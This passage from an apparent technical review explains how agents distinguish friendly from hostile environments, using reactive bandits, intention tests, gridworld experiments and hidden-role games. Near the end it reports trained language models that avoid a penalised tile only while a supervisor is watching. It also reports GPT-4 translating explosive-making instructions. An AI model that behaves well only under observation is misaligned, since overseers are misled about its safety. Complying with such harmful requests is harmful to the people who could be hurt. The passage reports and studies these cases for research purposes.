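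Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure that uses experiments to identify the agents in a system and their goals. The procedure fails in assistance games, where it treats all the decisions of the human and the assistant as those of a single agent because the two have the same payoff. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix in later work, but it is understandable, since a perfectly friendly assistant acts much like an extension of the human.

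### What an act is for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed under it. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

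When someone acts for several reasons, one looks for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action just as good. Unlike Rabin's kindness function, this method can separate harm that a person aims at from harm he only foresees. The table applies the method to two beekeepers in Game B who both put the hives by the fence (R). For each, it gives the value of R, counting his care or spite, and the value L would have if some of R's results were certain anyway.

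| | R | L, with the honey money guaranteed | L, with the nuisance to the café guaranteed | L, with both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| λ = −0.2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

For the neutral beekeeper, guaranteeing the money is enough to make L as good as R, so the nuisance is a side effect. The mildly spiteful beekeeper needs the nuisance guaranteed too, so he intends both.

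Ward and colleagues' definition covers only outcomes that the agent wants. Lawyers also speak of indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when a man bombs a plane for the insurance money. The neutral beekeeper may therefore be to blame for the nuisance even though he doesn't intend it.

### Testing the environment in the two-box game

Both definitions suggest experiments on the environment in the two-box game. Suppose that it delivers the reward by loading one of two chutes, each leading to one box, and that the agent always picks box 1. To test for agency, an experimenter crosses the chutes, so that chute 1 now leads to box 2, and tells the environment. To test for intention, she uncrosses them and fixes the agent's payoff, so that it no longer matters where the reward goes. If the bandits' priors apply to the chutes, Ortega and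 Legg's formula gives these probabilities of loading chute 1:

| Environment | Normally | Chutes crossed | Agent's payoff fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit A, neutral | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bandit B, friendly | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bandit C, adversarial | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Machine wired to copy bandit B's normal reactions | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Bandits B and C both adapt to the crossed chutes, so both are agents, and the test of agency alone doesn't show which is friendly. The direction of the change shows this, because B shifts the reward towards the box that the agent picks and C shifts it away. When the agent's payoff no longer depends on the bandits, both return to their priors. By Ward and colleagues' definition, B therefore intended the agent to win and C intended it to lose.

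The wired machine responds to each of the agent's strategies exactly as bandit B does, so nobody could distinguish the two from a record of normal play. But the machine keeps loading chute 1 after the experimenter has crossed the chutes. Like the thermostat, it isn't an agent on its own, although whoever wired it may be one.

The donor who always rewards box 1 has a β of zero, like bandit A. Unlike bandit A, he will switch to chute 2 when he hears that the chutes have changed, and he can keep his money if the agent is sure to get its reward anyway. These experiments therefore show that he intends to help, which the reactive model can't show.

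Such experiments need more than a record of what the environment did, because someone has to be able to change the effects of its actions, and the environment has to know about the change. If nobody tells bandit B about the crossed chutes, it will look just like the wired machine. The experimenter also has to measure what the environment wants. Suppose the environment earns money whenever the agent finds the reward. If the experimenter doesn't measure these earnings, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will wrongly identify the agent's reward as the environment's goal.

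Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition, one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals and one based only on how its behaviour changes. They prove that the two agree for an agent that does what is best for it under every change the experimenter makes and that chose its action only because it was strictly better than the alternative. For real systems, the two versions can disagree. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did so, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it changed its behaviour once the user was certain to know the method already. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognised what the text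 was about, or have given more weight to avoiding harm.

The café owner's offer of 1.5 to move the hives has a similar weakness. If the beekeeper refuses, he may be spiteful or may doubt that she will pay.

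## Telling friend from foe by experience

An experimenter can cross the chutes and see how the environment responds. An agent that only seeks reward usually can't, so it has to judge the environment from its own choices and their results.

### Two boxes in three rooms

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this ability. The agent moves around a grid and starts each episode in one of three rooms. Every room has two boxes, one of which holds a reward of 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each step. A friend places the reward in the green room, a foe places it in the red room, and its placement in the white room is random. The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from its past choices, giving recent ones more weight. The friend puts the reward in the box it predicts the agent will pick, and the foe puts it in the other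 box.

As in the two-box game, the agent should be predictable with the friend and random with the foe. In the white room, it should learn which box contains the reward more often. Leike and colleagues wanted a single algorithm that could learn all three strategies, but they trained it in each room separately to make evaluation easier.

Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and takes the best one, except for a share of random moves that shrinks during training. A2C learns a probability for each action directly. They trained each algorithm for a million steps in each of 20 runs and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

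| Room | Rainbow | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Optimal in most runs | Optimal in most runs |
| Random | Good in most runs | Almost optimal |
| Foe | Fairly good at first, poor later | Almost optimal |

In the foe's room, Rainbow learned to walk up against a wall and stay there until a random move took it left or right, which made its choice of box random. This worked fairly well while random moves were common, but by the end of training only 1 move in 100 was random.

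A2C's results don't show that it could tell a friend from a foe. Each trained copy had met only one of the two and had adjusted to whatever earned reward in that setting, so it could behave suitably without telling them apart.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the rooms into text and tested four language models from 2025 in them. The prompt contained the grid, the possible moves and the last four steps, but did not explain the goal or the scoring.

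| Model | Average score (maximum about 40) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 38.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 27.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.3 |

Including the penalty for walking, a model that finds the reward scores about 45, and one that opens the wrong box scores about −5. Blind guessing would therefore average about 20, and GPT-4.1-mini scored barely above that. Çağatan and Zhao describe the results as strong overall, but they report only one score per model for all three rooms, so a high score doesn't show that the model coped with the foe. The models also had little chance to learn who had placed the reward, because the prompt contained only about four steps of history, roughly the number it takes to walk to a box.

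### Outguessing the foe

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, studied only the foe's room. Their simplest version has no grid, and the agent gains 50 for picking the box with the reward and loses 50 for picking the other. The foe keeps a running estimate of how often the agent picks each box and puts the reward in the less likely one.

One experiment compared three learners. The first used ordinary Q-learning, which tracks only what each of its own actions has earned, and the foe exploited it. The second also tracked where the foe had recently put the reward, and it broke even. The third assumed that the foe was also predicting its choices, and it made a profit. In the grid version, the first learner lost again and the third profited again.

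The third learner could do better than a coin toss, which only breaks even, because this foe follows a simple rule. An agent that alternates between the boxes would also beat him. Once the agent has picked box 1, the foe's estimate for box 1 is above one half, so he puts the next reward in box 2, which the agent picks next. The agent therefore wins every round after the first. A friend who used the same estimates would put the reward in the box the agent had just left, so the agent would lose every round after the first. If the agent judged friend and foe by its winnings, it would mistake each for the other. Its winnings depend on how well the other party predicts as well as on what he wants, so this is again the problem of separating capability from care.

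*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same room as a security problem, in which an attacker chooses one of two targets and a defender tries to be at the same one. The defender knows from the start that she has an enemy. Gallego and colleagues' third learner has a similar advantage, because it assumes that the other player's payoffs are the opposite of its own.

### Learners that need a label

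One well-known method requires the user to label the other player a friend or a foe. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) extended Q-learning to two agents with opposite goals, where the best strategy may be random. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) added a friendly case. The learner estimates a value for each combination of its own action and the other player's. It assumes that a friend will join it in choosing the best combination, and it plays the minimax strategy against a foe.

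In the two-box game, suppose the other player sees the learner's strategy and responds perfectly. The learner's expected payoffs are then:

| | Other player is a friend | Other player is a foe |
|---|---|---|
| Label "friend": always picks one box | 1 | 0 |
| Label "foe": tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "friend" is therefore better only if the other player is more likely than not to be a friend. The learner never revises the label during the game.

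In Games A and B, the label changes what the learner expects but not what it does, because U is better for Row whatever the other player does. The learner expects 4 in Game A and 1 in Game B if the other player is labelled a friend, and 1 and −2 if he is labelled a foe. The beekeeper always plays R, so the friend label predicts the payoff correctly in Game A and the foe label does in Game B. The method has no label for a player like him, who is looking after his own income in both games.

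A learner that treats everyone as a foe also misses profitable compromises. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) studied learners that see other players' actions but not their payoffs. Most of the leading algorithms did badly in some important repeated games because they couldn't make such compromises. Crandall and Goodrich argue that a learner has to balance limiting its losses against acting on its current beliefs about the others.

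### Ten rounds with an unknown bandit

An agent that isn't told a bandit's attitude can also learn the attitude parameter β from experience. Suppose the agent knows the prior that friendly bandit B and adversarial bandit C share, but not which of the two it faces. It picks box 1 every time, and gets a reward with probability 0.64 from B or 0.20 from C.

By Bayes' rule, each reward the agent finds multiplies the odds of a friend by about 3.3, and each miss multiplies them by about 0.44. If the bandit really is a friend, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

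0.64 log(0.64/0.20) + 0.36 log(0.36/0.80) ≈ 0.47

per round, using the unrounded probabilities. Over ten rounds this adds up to 4.74, which corresponds to odds of about 115 to 1.

The result depends heavily on luck. If the agent finds seven rewards in the ten rounds, the odds are about 350 to 1 in favour of a friend, but if it finds six, they are only 47 to 1. About one time in ten, a real friend supplies four or fewer, and the evidence then points towards a foe. Telling a friend from a neutral bandit takes longer. Ten rounds with a friend give average evidence of only about 3.4 to 1 against neutrality, and reaching 115 to 1 takes about 40 rounds.

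These odds apply only if the agent knows the prior. Otherwise it has to try a second strategy. If the probability that it picks box 1 changes from *p* to *p′*, the log-odds that the reward is in box 1 fall by 2β(*p* − *p′*). With bandit B, switching from always picking box 1 to always picking box 2 lowers the probability that the reward is in box 1 from 0.64 to 0.20. The log-odds fall from 0.59 to −1.41, a drop of 2, so β is 1.

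Ortega and colleagues combined this kind of inference with Thompson sampling, a method of choosing actions while still learning. The agent keeps a probability for each possible attitude. In every round it draws one attitude at random according to those probabilities, plays the best strategy for it and then updates the probabilities with the new evidence. The more likely the agent thinks an attitude is, the more often it plays the strategy for that attitude.

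Ortega and colleagues built an agent that, in their simulations, learned the true parameter very quickly and converged to the best mixed strategy. The standard algorithm UCB1, which favours arms that have given high payoffs or that it has seldom tried, didn't converge to that strategy. This is understandable, since UCB1 treats each arm's average payoff as fixed, whereas the reactive bandit's averages change with the agent's strategy. The simulated bandits behaved exactly as the model assumes, though. Ortega and Legg also note that learning over many rounds requires further assumptions, such as an environment that doesn't change over time.

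### What caution hides

Always tossing a coin protects an agent from an adversarial bandit. But every bandit then keeps to its prior, so the agent can't learn β or tell whether the bandit is adversarial.

An agent can lose a lot of reward while testing whether a bandit is a friend or a foe. If the bandit is a foe with a β of −1, an agent that always picks box 1 gets 0.20 per round instead of the 0.50 it would get from tossing a coin. Testing with box 2 loses less, because the agent still gets 0.36 per round from the foe. Ten rounds with box 2 provide average evidence of 115 to 1 if the bandit is a foe and 67 to 1 if it is a friend.

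An agent that tests more cautiously can lose more in total. If it picks box 1 only 60 percent of the time, it loses about a tenth as much per round to the foe as it would by always picking box 1. But the evidence builds up more than 20 times as slowly, so the agent loses about twice as much in total before reaching the same certainty.

Picking box 2 with probability 0.6 earns the agent slightly more from bandit C than tossing a coin does. The agent then needs about 250 rounds to reach odds of 115 to 1, which is fine if it has the time. This works only because the bandit's prior already favours box 2. With an even prior, the foe can exploit any lean towards one box.

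*Agent Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) describes an agent that probes its opponent rather than acting cautiously. The agent has no task of its own in its four-by-four grid and aims only to behave in ways that help a classifier identify its opponent's type. Most agents can't devote themselves to this, because they also have to earn payoffs while they learn about their opponents.

### Does the environment see the strategy?

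Ortega and Legg propose another test, which doesn't depend on their formula for the environment's response. Let π be the agent's strategy, *x* its action and *z* the environment's action. The test estimates the mutual information

*I*(π; *z* | *x*)

which measures how much knowing the strategy helps to predict the environment's action when one already knows the agent's. A neutral environment gives zero. If the quantity is positive, the environment must have some information about the strategy itself.

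A test for neutrality should hold the agent's action fixed. A woman who usually presses the coffee button on a vending machine usually gets coffee, so you can predict what the machine does from her habits. But once you know which button she pressed this time, knowing her habits doesn't improve your prediction, so the machine counts as neutral.

Suppose the agent flips a coin before each round to choose between two strategies: always picking box 1 or picking a box at random. If the bandits see which strategy it has chosen, the mutual information is 0.029 bits for friendly bandit B, 0.025 bits for adversarial bandit C and zero for neutral bandit A. An estimate from a limited number of rounds is rarely exactly zero even for a neutral bandit, and the agent would need around a hundred rounds to distinguish B or C from chance.

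B and C score almost the same because the test detects that they react to the agent's strategy, but not whether the reaction helps or harms the agent. To find out which is the friend, the agent has to compare its winnings under the two strategies. The test also misses a friend who sees the actual pick and puts the reward in that box. He scores zero, like the donor who always uses box 1, because once the pick is known, the strategy gives no further information about where the reward is.

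The test can also raise false alarms. Suppose the agent plays cautiously in the evenings, and the bandit's prior also happens to be different in the evenings. The strategy then predicts the bandit's action even though the bandit isn't reacting to it. Choosing the strategy by coin toss, as in the example, prevents this.

### Regret when the environment reacts

Research on bandits usually assumes either that each arm yields rewards at a fixed rate or that an opponent can set the rewards freely. Since 2012, Sébastien Bubeck, Aleksandrs Slivkins and others have developed algorithms that do nearly as well as possible in both cases without knowing which applies. This work inspired Ortega and Legg, but they point out that the algorithms don't include a friendly case or distinguish between degrees of friendliness and hostility.

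Regret, the usual measure of such algorithms, is also poorly suited to a friendly bandit. It is how much more an agent would have earned by choosing the best single arm in every round, with all the rewards unchanged. This is sensible if the bandit ignores the agent, but if the bandit reacts, a different strategy would have led to different rewards. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the agent's earnings with what another strategy would have earned from the start, including the bandit's reactions to it.

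The two measures can disagree even about which way the agent should change. These are average rewards per round, with the same prior as before:

| | Agent earns | Best single box, rewards left in place | Best single box, with the bandit's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosser with friendly bandit B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Always box 1 with friendly bandit B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Coin tosser with adversarial bandit C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

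The agent that always picks box 1 has no ordinary regret, because most of the rewards were in box 1. Its policy regret is 0.16 per round, because the bandit would have helped it more if it had picked box 2. Judged by ordinary regret, the coin tosser facing bandit C should have stuck to box 2, but the bandit would have reacted and left it with 0.36. Ortega and colleagues used a version of policy regret to compare their learner with standard bandit algorithms, and found a qualitative difference.

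No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. For example, a host might always put the reward where the agent wants it if the agent's first pick was box 1, but toss a coin to place it in every round if the first pick was box 2. A second host does the same with the boxes reversed. The agent has to make its first pick before it can tell the hosts apart, and if it picks wrongly, it loses half a reward per round on average from then on.

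### Foes who behave like friends

Learning from experience also assumes that a foe behaves like one. Suppose a foe plays exactly as friendly bandit B would for ten rounds because he knows that the eleventh will be worth 100. The odds of 115 to 1 don't apply to him, because they compared a friend with an openly hostile bandit. He and a real friend would produce the same ten rounds with the same probability, so those rounds are no evidence of which he is, and ten thousand such rounds wouldn't be either. Inferring goals from actions, as viewers did with the boulder and the flower, has the same weakness if the large agent knows that someone is watching.

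The agent does have some protection, because the foe must give something up to keep its disguise. If the agent always picks box 2, an imitator of bandit B lets it have 0.8 per round, whereas an open foe could have held it to 0.5. After *n* rounds, the imitator has given away 0.3*n*. If the last round is worth *S*, the imitator then gains *S*/2 by taking all of it instead of half. The imitator therefore benefits from the disguise only if *S* is more than 0.6*n*. After ten rounds, the agent can safely trust the bandit with a stake of up to 6. With a stake of 100, the agent should commit to a box only if it thinks the chance of an imitator is below 3/8, and the ten rounds have not lowered that chance.

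Hidden-role games are built around the problem of telling friend from foe. In Avalon, some players are secretly spies, and the group votes on whom to send on each mission. A spy on a mission can sabotage it or let it succeed to avoid suspicion. A failed mission proves that at least one spy took part, but a successful one proves little.

DeepRole, a program from 2019, plays five-player Avalon. It keeps a probability for each possible assignment of roles and learns how good its positions are by playing against itself. In online games it did better than human players, both as a teammate and as an opponent. However, everyone in Avalon knows how many spies there are, so the program starts with a sound estimate of how likely each player is to be one. People rarely have such an estimate when they meet a stranger.

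*AI Safety Gridworlds* also tests whether an agent behaves well only while someone is watching. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on a tile on the short path to the goal, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there half the time, and the agent can see whether he is. Leike and colleagues want the agent to take the longer path in both cases, and compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

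Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models in this room, and all four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. They then trained smaller models to earn as many points as possible. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 visible points per episode, or about 25 if every crossing of the tile is penalized. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, so a model that always crossed the tile would average at most 35 visible points. This one must therefore have usually taken the long way when the supervisor was present. The 15-point gap is what we would expect if it crossed every time he was away. Someone who watched only the supervised episodes would have thought the model safe, though there is no sign that it meant to deceive anyone. It had simply learned when crossing loses points. The training run had not finished when these results were recorded.
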